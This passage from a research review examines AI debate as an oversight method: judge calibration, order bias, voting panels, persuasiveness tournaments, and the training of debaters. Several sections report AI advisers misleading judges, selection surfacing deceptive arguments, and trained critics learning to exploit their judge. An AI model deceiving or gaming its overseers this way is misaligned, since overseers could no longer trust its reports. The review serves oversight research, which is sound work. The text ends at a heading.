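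Pooling added less in Carro and colleagues' study. They report that the accuracy of confidence-weighted voting rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, but that compares groups' votes before and after a debate, so it includes the benefit of the debate itself. A fairer baseline for pooling is individuals who had already read the debate, 61.3% of whom were right. A simple majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and weighting votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%. The percentages imply 72 groups, so weighting produced two more correct group answers. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% when people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator.

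The difference between the studies is partly arithmetic. If three judges are each right 61.3% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right only about 67% of the time. Voting amplifies the judges' existing tendency, so it can lower accuracy when most of them favor the wrong answer. Before reading the debates, Carro and colleagues' judges were right slightly less than half the time, and their majority votes were right 43.1% of the time.

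## Does model judges' confidence track whether they are right?

Model judges are usually more confident than their accuracy justifies. In 2024 experiments, GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident under every protocol tested. Some newer commercial models report an average confidence close to their accuracy. But a judge whose instructions contain a false belief is most confident when its verdict agrees with that belief.

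### Two ways to get a confidence from a model

One way is to compare the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B" as its next token. They depend on the scores the model computes for those two tokens, $z_A$ and $z_B$:

$$c_A = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_A-z_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of 3.9 gives 98%.

The other way is to ask the judge to write down its confidence as a number. The judge generates this number as text, so it need not match the probabilities the judge assigns to "A" and "B". A model could put 99.9% on "A" and then write "80", perhaps because people often write round numbers like 80 when they are fairly confident. The probability of "A" also depends on when researchers measure it. If the judge has just written a paragraph concluding that Debater A won, "A" is almost certain to come next, however close the decision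 was.

Training also affects accuracy and calibration differently. Khan and colleagues expected better calibrated probabilities from GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 not trained to act as an assistant, but they couldn't use it as a judge because it always chose answer A.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when asked for a probability, and that the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer clustered near 0% and 100%. They then trained it further on verdicts that people had given in Michael's and Khan's experiments. The training taught the model to write its confidence, but the probabilities it assigned to the two debaters' names were the best calibrated. On held-out transcripts, the trained judge was more accurate and better calibrated than the original in both debate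 and consultancy. Training on human verdicts from similar debates therefore corrected at least some of GPT-4-Turbo's overconfidence.

### GPT-4-Turbo on the transcripts people judged

Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the same transcripts their human judges had read and measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave to the answers "A" and "B". It was overconfident in both debate and consultancy, whether or not a human judge had asked questions, and most of all in consultancy. It was best calibrated in debates where a human judge had asked questions. Khan and colleagues think reading those questions helped the model, perhaps by showing it what a careful reader doubted.

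Low accuracy would make consultancy look worse even if the model were equally confident in both protocols. The expected calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence $\bar c$ and overall accuracy $a$:

$$\text{ECE} \ge |\bar c - a|$$

In the main test, this judge was right in 54% of consultancies and 76% of debates. If its confidence had averaged 90% (a made-up figure) in both, its calibration error would have been at least 0.36 in consultancy and 0.14 in debate.

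Selective accuracy was higher in debate than in consultancy at every level of coverage. Part of that lead comes from debate's higher overall accuracy, but accuracy in consultancy was not high even on the judge's most confident verdicts. Khan and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, but uniform overconfidence would leave selective accuracy unchanged, so the judge's confidence must have ranked its verdicts poorly. A likely reason is that the judge tended to believe its adviser, which was wrong half the time, so its confidence reflected how convincing the adviser was.

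Khan and colleagues contrast this overconfidence with the underconfidence of their human judges, but they measured confidence differently for each. The human judges could give at most 95%, while the model's token probabilities could approach 100%.

The 95% limit on people's answers can exaggerate the contrast between their underconfidence and the model's overconfidence, but it can't explain all of it. Suppose the model is right 85% of the time when its confidence is 99%. Recording those verdicts as 95% would reduce the gap from 14 points to 10, and the model would still be overconfident. People were also underconfident well below the limit. The comparison would be fairer if the model had to write a number between 5 and 95, as the people did.

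### Swapping the order of the answers

A judge that responds only to the arguments should reach the same verdict if the two answers trade places. Khan and colleagues had each model judge every debate in both orders. They expected GPT-4-Turbo's confidence to be near 50% when the swap reversed its verdict, because the order of the answers should sway only an undecided judge.

Average confidence was lower when the verdict changed, but in "25% of the total cases" the model reversed its verdict and was still more than 98% confident. That phrase could mean 25% of all the cases tested or 25% of those where the verdict changed.

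When the model gives opposite verdicts in the two orders, one of them must be wrong. If the 25% refers to all cases, and the model was over 98% confident in both orders, then at least one in eight of its verdicts was wrong despite that confidence. If the 25% refers only to reversals, the share is smaller and depends on how common reversals were.

On either reading, position had a very large effect in these cases. Let $e$ be the log-odds that the arguments alone would give an answer, and let $b$ be the boost that the answer gets from its favoured position. In one order the judge's log-odds are $e+b$, and in the other they are $e-b$. For confidence to exceed 98% on opposite sides, we need

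$$e+b > \ln 49 \quad\text{and}\quad e-b < -\ln 49, \quad\text{so}\quad b > \ln 49$$

Position alone multiplied the judge's odds for the same answer by more than 49. Averaging the judge's probabilities for that answer across the two orders would give about 50%, which is the right confidence when the verdict depends on the order. Swapping the order is therefore an easy test for false certainty, and it doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

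Position still influenced small open models when their instructions contained a true belief about the topic. The next table pools the various ways Carro and colleagues gave the open models such a belief, with Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison.

| Judge with a true belief | Correct argument first | Correct argument second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.2% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 53.4% |
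| Gemma-3-4B | 71.6% | 19.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.9% | 96.0% |

Claude's difference was not significant. The open models favoured the first argument, but earlier work by Carro's group, in which debaters spoke in turn, found a preference for the second speaker. The direction of the bias varies too much for a fixed adjustment to correct it, so experimenters need to run both orders.

### Newer models that report a number

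Carro and colleagues asked their model judges to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The next table compares average confidence with accuracy for commercial models that had no special instructions.

| Judge and protocol | Accuracy afterwards | Average confidence afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 90.4% | 87.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 96.0% | 96.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.3% | 95.4 |
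| GPT-4o, debate | 84.8% | 89.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 78.9% | 84.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 76.6% | 81.5 |

In every row, average confidence is within six points of accuracy. Each row covers about 200 verdicts, so chance could explain most of the gaps. These judges seem far better calibrated than GPT-4-Turbo, but their confidence was also close to their accuracy before the debate. Much of the agreement therefore comes from the judges already knowing most of the facts.

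The match between a judge's average confidence and its accuracy can weaken during a debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by 6.3 points, while its confidence fell by only 1.4 points. Even when the averages match, a judge may be no more confident in its right verdicts than in its wrong ones.

A measure called AUROC tests that ability. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

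$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A score of 1 means the judge's confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and 0.5 means its confidence carries no information about which are right. A score below 0.5 means the judge tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

Carro and colleagues computed AUROC for judges whose instructions contained a true or a false general belief, in the experiments where several judges considered each debate. After the debate, AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.89 for judges with a true belief and between 0.10 and 0.37 for judges with a false belief. The judges with a false belief therefore tended to be more confident in wrong answers than in right ones.

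Both results occurred because the judges were more confident in answers that agreed with the belief they were assigned. Those answers were usually right when the belief was true and usually wrong when it was false. When Carro and colleagues separated the two influences statistically, agreement with the assigned belief added 10.0 points of confidence and being right added 3.5.

These judges may just have been following instructions, so the result is weak evidence about beliefs a model acquires in training. It still suggests a risk in filtering verdicts by confidence. A model given a false premise could be most confident in the verdicts that follow from it, and a confidence threshold would then keep those verdicts and discard the ones in which the model corrected the premise.

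In one experiment, Carro and colleagues adjusted the internal activations of Gemma, a small open model, to resemble those of a character likely to hold true beliefs about science. After the debate, Gemma's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 28.4%, while its average confidence rose from 93.8 to 94.3. A supervisor could not have detected the drop in accuracy by setting a threshold on these confidence scores.

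### Repeated verdicts from one model

In debate, majority voting raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by four points, removing 19% of its mistakes. Khan and colleagues found that votes beyond the third added nothing. In consultancy, voting slightly lowered accuracy.

As with people, voting amplifies the judge's existing tendency. If a single verdict on a given transcript is right with probability $p$, a majority of three is right with probability

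$$p^2(3-2p)$$

which is higher than $p$ only when $p$ is above one half. A judge who tends to believe its adviser will do better with right advisers and worse with wrong ones. Since consultancy has equal numbers of each, the two effects roughly cancel.

In debate, the small gain from pooling the model's verdicts shows that the model often repeated its mistakes. A four-point gain that removes 19% of mistakes implies that single verdicts were about 79% accurate. If all the transcripts were equally hard and the mistakes independent, three votes would have raised accuracy to about 89%, and five to about 93%. Accuracy was actually about 83%, however many votes were added. Pooling human verdicts produced a larger gain relative to the mistakes that remained, but those verdicts came from different people reading different transcripts.

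Resampling also can't reveal a judge's preference for one position if every sample presents the answers in the same order, because a judge that always favours answer A would give the same verdict every time.

### Panels of models

Carro and colleagues tested whether model judges would do better together than alone. They used panels of three or seven judges, some made up entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Each judge's instructions contained either a true or a false belief about the general topic, and one belief always outnumbered the other by one judge. The majority held the true belief in half the panels and the false belief in the other half. The judges read a debate and gave individual verdicts, which the team either counted as votes or followed with a three-round discussion.

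This design keeps average accuracy near 50%, because a panel whose members follow their instructions is right only when most of them were assigned the true belief. In panels of three, majority votes were right 95.5% of the time when the majority held the true belief and 12.1% when it held the false one, an average of 53.8%. These averages are a poor guide to how the same models would vote without assigned beliefs, but comparisons between decision methods are more useful.

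In panels of seven with a false majority, weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy to 42.9%, compared with 20.7% for a simple majority vote. With a true majority, weighting lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 81.3%. Both changes occurred because weighting let a confident minority outvote the majority. Average accuracy overall was 62.1% with weighting and 56.3% without, but the debate did not improve the weighted votes, which were already 63.1% accurate before the judges read it. Larger panels did not reliably improve accuracy under any method.

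Discussion among copies of the same model did no better. In panels of three, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When panels had to agree, 53.8% of minority judges changed sides, and panel accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022).

Minority judges with the true belief were more confident than those with a false belief (81.5 compared with 78.7) and faced less confident majorities, yet they gave way to the majority more often (29.3% of cases compared with 21.1%). This difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.22). It suggests that false positions may have been more persuasive in these discussions, or that judges with false beliefs followed their instructions more stubbornly.

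Panels that mixed five different models showed the opposite pattern from panels of Claude copies. In mixed panels of seven, minority judges who held the correct answer abandoned it 11.1% of the time, while those who held a wrong answer adopted the correct one 27.8% of the time. In panels of Claude copies, these rates were 16.5% and 8.6%. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006), while the accuracy of panels of copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%.

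Diversity is a plausible explanation, since copies of one model are likely to fall for the same bad argument. But each judge in the mixed panels also had a different demographic description, and some of the models were better than Claude Sonnet 4 at rejecting an assigned false belief. Carro and colleagues didn't test these differences separately.

Discussion also made confidence less useful for separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Afterwards, AUROC was 0.44 and 0.48 for panels of Claude copies (one figure for each panel size), slightly below the 0.5 expected from chance, and 0.59 and 0.61 for mixed panels. A supervisor who wanted to use the judges' confidence would do better to record it before they talked to each other.

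### What is known about current models

No debate study appears to have published a calibration curve for a judge model released in 2026. The newest judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, were released in late 2025, and the comparison of their average confidence with their accuracy is only a partial test of calibration. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues compared human judges with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, but their main results include calibration only for the humans.

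The nearest recent evidence comes from systems in which several models debate and settle on an answer without a separate judge. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), models discussed whether the evidence supported claims. Their confidence was only slightly better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.535 in the first round and 0.606 in the second. In the second round, the models were right 62.9% of the time when their confidence was between 60% and 70%, but only about 58% of the time when it was 90% or more. Second-round confidence had a correlation of 0.69 with first-round confidence and only 0.10 with being correct.

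*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared models that discussed their answers with models that revised them alone. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, the model Ministral averaged 98.1% confidence after discussion but answered only 14.4% correctly. Discussion also made confidence less informative about whether an answer was correct. On hard exam questions, a Qwen model was 4.2 points more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones when it worked alone, but only 1.4 points more confident after discussion.

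These models were defending or revising their own answers, which may make them more confident than a judge with no stake in either side, so we can't infer from these results how well a separate judge would be calibrated. But the results resemble those from the panels of Claude copies, where confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones after the judges had talked.

Statistical correction can reduce overconfidence without retraining the model. In Platt scaling, researchers take questions with known answers and fit a curve that converts a raw score $s$ into a probability:

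$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha s+\beta)}}$$

*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) applied Platt scaling to models that shared their confidence while debating. In one pairing on exam questions, final accuracy was 83.5% with Platt scaling and 80.1% with raw confidence scores. In some other cases, raw scores did as well or slightly better.

Platt scaling can correct the percentages a single judge reports, but if $\alpha$ is positive, it keeps the verdicts in the same order of confidence, so selective accuracy at any given coverage doesn't change. It could lower GPT-4-Turbo's inflated confidence in consultancy, but it couldn't identify which advisers had misled the model. A curve fitted to judges with true beliefs would also mislead a supervisor if the next judge had a false belief, because the same high score would then usually accompany a wrong answer.

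## Do more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate?

On QuALITY questions, debates between more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate, at least when the judges are language models (Khan et al., 2024). Tests on other tasks have found a smaller effect or none. In consultancy, more persuasive advisers make judges less accurate.

A developer can train debaters to be more persuasive without knowing the correct answers, because the judge's verdict determines who won. An answer key is needed only to check whether the winner was right. If more persuasive debaters also make judges more accurate, rewarding debaters for winning will make verdicts more accurate. Otherwise, it could make debaters better at misleading the judge.

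### Measuring persuasiveness without an answer key

Khan and colleagues based their measure of persuasiveness on the win rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks a debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping answers, and the researchers averaged the two win rates. A debater with an average above one half is more persuasive than its opponent.

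Twenty debaters competed in a tournament, all versions of GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 or Claude 1.3. Some used best-of-N, which selects one argument from up to 32 candidates per turn. Others used critique-and-refinement, in which a model that could read the story criticised a draft and the debater then revised it. A few combined the two. Pairing every debater with every other would have taken 190 matches, so the tournament used the Swiss system from chess, which pairs players with similar records. Each debater met four opponents on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge.

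The team then converted the win rates into Elo ratings, a system devised for ranking chess players. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the system predicts that the debater rated $E_1$ will win this share of their debates:

$$\bar\omega_1 = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

Only the difference between ratings matters, so the team set the rating of Claude 2.1 without best-of-N or critiques to zero. The team chose the other ratings to minimise the squared differences between predicted and observed win rates.

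Nothing so far requires an answer key. To see whether having the right answer helps, the team used one to split each debater into two players, one defending correct answers with rating $E^C$ and one defending incorrect answers with rating $E^I$. In self-play, when two copies of the same model debate, the judge is accurate exactly when the copy with the correct answer wins. The formula therefore predicts

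$$\text{judge accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(E^C-E^I)/400}}$$

If a model's rating is 200 points higher when it defends correct answers, the exponent is −0.5 and predicted accuracy is $1/(1+0.316)$, or 76%.

| Advantage of the correct side, in Elo points | Predicted judge accuracy in self-play |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 300 | 85% |
| 400 | 91% |

The formula can also be used in reverse, to convert accuracy into an advantage. GPT-4-Turbo's 76% accuracy as a judge in the main test corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points, and the human judges' 88% corresponds to nearly 350.

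The formula also implies that when a debater improves, judges of its self-play debates become more accurate only if it improves more at defending correct answers than incorrect ones. If it gains 100 rating points whichever answer it defends, it will beat its old opponents more often, but the judge will be no more accurate, because the difference between its ratings for correct and incorrect answers hasn't changed.

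### The result of the tournament

Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. Debaters had higher persuasiveness ratings when they defended correct answers, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. The team then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. Judge accuracy rose strongly with the debater's overall rating, which the team had calculated without using the correct answers.

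The underlying model affected persuasiveness most, and GPT-4-Turbo was the most persuasive. Best-of-N raised ratings more than critiques did, although GPT-4-Turbo gained nothing from more than 16 candidates. The team suspects that the 32-candidate version's arguments were too varied because it used a setting that makes the model's output more random.

The 20 debaters came from only four models, so much of the correlation could reflect other differences between those models. But accuracy also rose as the team increased the number of candidates for a single model, so those differences can't explain the whole trend.

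The debaters' quotations suggest why persuasiveness and accuracy rose together. More persuasive debaters used more and longer verified quotes, while weaker debaters more often repeated quotes or invented them. The judge was told to trust only verified quotes, so a debater's rating partly measured how well it found real evidence in the story. This skill should help the side with the right answer more, because the story usually contains better evidence for that answer. Debaters that became more persuasive through style or confidence might not improve accuracy in the same way.

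### Why persuasive advisers make judges less accurate

In consultancy, the same kinds of optimisation lowered accuracy. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Let $w_R$ be the share of judges an adviser convinces when it defends the right answer, and $w_W$ the share it convinces when it defends the wrong one. Its overall win rate is $w = (w_R + w_W)/2$, and

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(w_R + (1-w_W)\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_R - w_W)$$

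Because $w_R$ can't exceed 1, an adviser with a high overall win rate must be convincing many judges of wrong answers. For any $w$ of at least one half, this gives

$$\text{accuracy} \le \tfrac{3}{2} - w$$

A judge whose adviser wins 80% of the time can be right at most 70% of the time. This limit doesn't apply to self-play debate, where one copy of the model wins whenever the other loses, so the average win rate is always 50%, however persuasive the model is.

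This limit doesn't lower accuracy while advisers are still well below it. Khan and colleagues also found that best-of-N, which selects the most persuasive of several arguments, helped advisers more when they defended wrong answers. They suggest that training had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, which left more room to improve on the wrong ones. Best-of-N also let the models find deceptive approaches.

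The debates provide some evidence for this explanation. When the team scored 16 candidate arguments for a turn, the scores varied more for the debater with the wrong answer, so choosing the best one should have helped that debater more. Yet the correct side's advantage grew in debate.

The difference probably arises because debate has a real opponent. The scoring model compared each candidate argument with a dummy reply that only asserted the other answer was better. A misleading argument can score well against that reply and still lose to a debater who quotes the line in the story that contradicts it. In consultancy nobody quotes that line, so the selected argument remains persuasive.

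### When people debate or judge

Michael and colleagues saw the same divergence when human debaters, who were more skilful, replaced GPT-4. Judges were six points more accurate in debate and six points less accurate in consultancy. Each change could be due to chance. Together they shift the difference in accuracy by 12 points in favour of debate, with a rough 95% interval of −4 to +28.

The evidence that skilled advisers deceive judges is stronger. Human advisers with the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4 advisers. If about half the sessions of each kind had an adviser with the wrong answer, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

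The improvement in debate, if it is real, may not come from better arguing, because human debaters also quoted more of the story than GPT-4 did.

Khan and colleagues tested the relationship more directly on people by having them judge two of the weaker debaters from the tournament, Claude 2.1 choosing from four candidate arguments and GPT-3.5-Turbo choosing from 16. People gave 519 verdicts on 32 questions and were less accurate in these debates than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. This agrees with the tournament results, although the questions were different.

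The order of the two weaker debaters fits less well. The next table gives their ratings, averaged over several model judges, and the rating of the strongest debater that people judged.

| Debater | Elo rating with model judges | Human accuracy in its debates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 16 candidates | 141 | 88% |
| Claude 2.1, four candidates | 79 | Lower |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 16 candidates | −60 | Lower, and close to Claude 2.1's |

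Claude is rated 139 points above GPT-3.5-Turbo, so it should win about 69% of their debates before a model judge. GPT-4-Turbo is rated 62 points above Claude and should win only 59% of theirs. Human judges' accuracy did not follow these ratings. They were about equally accurate with Claude and GPT-3.5-Turbo, even though the rating gap is larger between those two than between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude.

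Accuracy in self-play can't establish Khan and colleagues' conclusion that people and models find different things persuasive, though the conclusion is plausible. Two debaters can differ greatly in persuasiveness and still produce the same judge accuracy if each has the same advantage when it defends the right answer. To compare what people and models find persuasive, the team would have needed people to judge debates between Claude and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The result does show that ratings from model judges don't reliably predict how much a debater will help people.

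### A weaker trend on other tasks

Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues repeated the analysis on their wider set of tasks. They rated five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro choosing the best of four arguments. Each debate had one round, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 512 pairings drawn equally from the datasets.

All five debaters were more persuasive when they defended correct answers. This advantage grew only slightly with debater skill on tasks where the judge couldn't see the text, and showed no clear trend on text-only tasks where the judge saw everything. More persuasive debaters also made the judge somewhat more accurate when the text was hidden, but on the text-only tasks both the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy varied little. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges who can examine the question for themselves depend less on what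 debaters tell them.

Choosing the best of four arguments raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating but did not significantly improve judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for training, since best-of-N is supposed to approximate what training would do. However, they had the debater's own model compare the four candidates with one another, while Khan and colleagues used a copy of the judge to score up to 32. Selecting among only four arguments may not have changed the debates enough to affect accuracy.

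The ratings also depend on the judge. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because models give higher ratings to writing that resembles their own. If so, the ratings partly reflect a debater's similarity to the judge rather than its persuasiveness.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the related question of how the success of oversight depends on the gap in general ability between the overseer and the systems it oversees. They measured general ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They also gave each model separate ratings as a judge and as a debater, based on how often judges reached the right verdict.

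On TruthfulQA, models with higher general ability were better judges, but a debater's general ability made almost no difference to its rating. The patterns were similar on QuALITY and on the logic problems in PrOntoQA. On BoolQ, general ability made little difference to judge or debater ratings.

Engels and colleagues regard the flat line for debaters as promising because it suggests that a good judge could remain effective against very persuasive debaters. But this result is weaker than the one from Khan and colleagues' tournament. Debaters in this study score when the judge is wrong, so if more capable debaters made judges more accurate, the debaters' ratings should have fallen as their ability rose. The ratings stayed level, which means that more capable debaters made judges neither more nor less accurate. General ability is also only a rough substitute for persuasiveness, which may be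 why the two studies differ on QuALITY.

The study's headline figure for debate is a 51.7% chance of successful oversight when the system being overseen is 400 points above the overseer. In a direct comparison, a gap that size means people should prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. The estimate allows for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply:

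$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps, which the team chose to make success as likely as possible, and $p_j$ is the chance that step $j$ succeeds.

Debate's 51.7% chance of success is less than two points better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. The chance of success in the study's three other oversight games was far lower, between 9.4% and 13.5%, but random play almost never wins those games. Comparing them directly with debate is therefore misleading, as Engels and colleagues partly acknowledge. The 51.7% is also an extrapolation from fitted lines, and the team did not measure any judge's accuracy across such a chain.

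### Do debaters argue better for what they believe?

In the experiments so far, a debater "lies" when it defends the answer marked wrong, even if the model itself would have chosen that answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separated belief from correctness by using questions with no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas. The researchers asked four models each question five times and again in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's position was stable. The models then argued both sides, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

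All four debaters had higher Elo ratings when they defended the position they had taken beforehand. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the claim behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But when GPT-5-chat compared single arguments by the same model, it usually preferred those that contradicted the model's own position. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and they cited more evidence.

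The judge's own views may explain this puzzle. When both debaters spoke at once, Haiku chose the same position on a given question in 84.5% of its verdicts, whoever was defending it. If the debaters' beliefs often matched Haiku's, a debater arguing for its own belief was usually also arguing for the position Haiku already favoured, and could win more often with worse arguments. To rule this out, the team would need judges whose opinions differ from the debaters'.

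Even if debaters are more persuasive when they believe the answer they defend, the effect on judge accuracy depends on whether the belief is true. On questions the model would answer correctly, belief adds to the correct side's advantage. On questions the model would get wrong, both copies in a self-play debate share the false belief, and the copy assigned the right answer has to argue against it. Debate would then help least on the questions the model gets wrong, where an overseer most needs help.

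### Objections to the tournament result

The clearest limitation is that the tournament used only one dataset. Khan and colleagues had tried others in earlier work. With GPT-4 as both debaters and judge, debate did worse on ten benchmarks than the best single-model method, except on TruthfulQA. With Claude 2 judging GPT-4 debaters, accuracy on exam questions was no better than without a debate. These trials didn't vary persuasiveness, but they suggest that the tournament used a dataset on which debate works unusually well.

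Some readers have objected to the title *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* for this reason. It reads as a general law, and someone who sees only the title could conclude that making models more persuasive is safe. Changing "leads" to "led" would have made the title accurate without making it longer, which answers the defence that a title has room only for the main idea and that qualifications belong in the abstract. The results of Kenton and colleagues lend the objection some support, since the trend weakened on other tasks.

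A more basic objection is that best-of-N can choose only among arguments the model already tends to write. If a model would produce some highly deceptive argument once in a thousand attempts, 16 attempts will include it only about 1.6% of the time, but training could make it common. Michael and colleagues raise a similar worry about their human debaters, who may have failed to find the best dishonest strategies or given up too early. In both studies, the judges' high accuracy may partly reflect weak debating by the side with the wrong answer.

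The models' honesty training makes this worse. A debater that readily concedes when it has the wrong answer gives the correct side a large advantage, and that advantage doesn't show how debate would work with a determined liar. Khan and colleagues point out that if such a debater always conceded, accuracy would be 100% and the method would be useless. They therefore gave both sides the same instructions, never told a debater that its answer was wrong, and improved their prompts based on win rates instead of accuracy.

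Concessions probably don't explain the upward trend, though. A debater that often concedes will often lose, so it has a low rating, but its judges are very accurate. If weak debaters had conceded more than strong ones, accuracy would have tended to fall as ratings rose. The models' honesty is a better reason to doubt the size of the correct side's advantage than to doubt that the advantage grew within this group of debaters.

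The gain also depends partly on which model selects the arguments. When the team selected them with GPT-4-Base instead of the judge model, GPT-4-Turbo, verdicts were less accurate, and accuracy rose less clearly with the debaters' ratings. Those ratings came from the original tournament, so they may not have been right for the new debates.

This comparison is hard to interpret because GPT-4-Base is strongly biased towards answer A, and a selector that hardly responds to the arguments won't improve them much. The team also kept GPT-4-Turbo as selector and changed the judge to Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Accuracy still rose with the debaters' ratings, so the trend doesn't require the selector and the judge to be the same model.

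Judges' preference for longer arguments is the clearest evidence that arguments can become more persuasive without becoming more truthful. Khan and colleagues ran a small tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo each argued at target lengths of 100, 200 and 300 words. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, longer arguments earned higher ratings. The team had first noticed the problem when critiques made arguments longer and raised win rates, and they couldn't tell whether the arguments had improved.

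In the main experiments, the team asked debaters for about 100 words per argument and rejected drafts outside a range of 70 to 150. One argument could still be twice as long as another, so length could have influenced some ratings. Length can't explain why GPT-4-Turbo ranked first, because its arguments stayed closer to 100 words than those of the other models. Without these limits, rewarding debaters for winning would probably have trained them to write more.

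### AI systems that out-persuade experts

The tournament's best debater was a model from 2023, and newer systems are much better at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems were more persuasive than ordinary people, professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, an AI raised more than three times as much money for a charity as canvassers from a British fundraising firm did.

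The systems' advantage seems to have come from supplying more information more quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. Model judges also prefer long arguments, and this result suggests that word limits would matter for human judges too. Michael's and Khan's teams both set word limits, so their results may not hold for debates in which an AI can write at any length.

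Each person in these conversations heard from only one persuader, which makes them more like consultancy than debate. The results are a reason to expect that people who rely on one AI adviser will be easier to mislead than the people who judged GPT-4 in 2023. They don't show how accurately people would judge a debate between two such systems, because the study measured changes in attitudes and donations, which have no correct answer. A direct test would have people judge debates between current models that differ in persuasiveness, using equal word limits and questions with known answers.

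## What happens to judges when debaters are trained to win?

Researchers have trained debaters in a few experiments since 2023. In the clearest success, a judge became four percentage points more accurate on questions about short stories. In two 2026 experiments on mathematics, the models that wrote solutions got better at solving the problems, but some of the critics arguing against them learned to exploit the judge. One of these judges grew much worse at recognising correct solutions, while the other held up better under a protocol that limited how much the critic could write.

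### Why training is a harder test than choosing among samples

In most persuasiveness experiments, debaters improved without training, often by writing several arguments and using the most convincing one. Picking the most convincing of 16 arguments makes any given argument at most 16 times as common, so one that a model writes once in a thousand attempts stays rare.

Training has no such limit. A common form of reinforcement learning rewards a model for winning and penalises it for drifting away from its original behaviour. The best trade-off between the two is a model that writes argument $y$ with probability

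$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the one-in-a-thousand argument always earns a reward of 1 while every other earns 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, training would multiply its odds by about 22,000, and the model would end up using it 96% of the time.

Training can also produce behaviour that the original model would almost never show, because each small change to the model makes new arguments likely enough to try, as Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*. The judge usually stays the same during training, so a debater gets thousands of chances to find the judge's weaknesses. In a debate the opponent is learning too, and researchers hope it will expose misleading arguments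 as fast as the debater finds them.

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, described the first attempt to train debaters to win. Two copies of Claude 2 each wrote one argument about a QuALITY story without seeing the other's, and reinforcement learning rewarded the winner. Trained debaters beat earlier versions of themselves, but judges were not clearly more accurate with stronger debaters. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on correct answers, and its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. Both figures average over the same set of debaters, so the gain came from the judge's training. A judge that had the same training but saw no arguments stayed at about 67%.

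### Self-play on short stories

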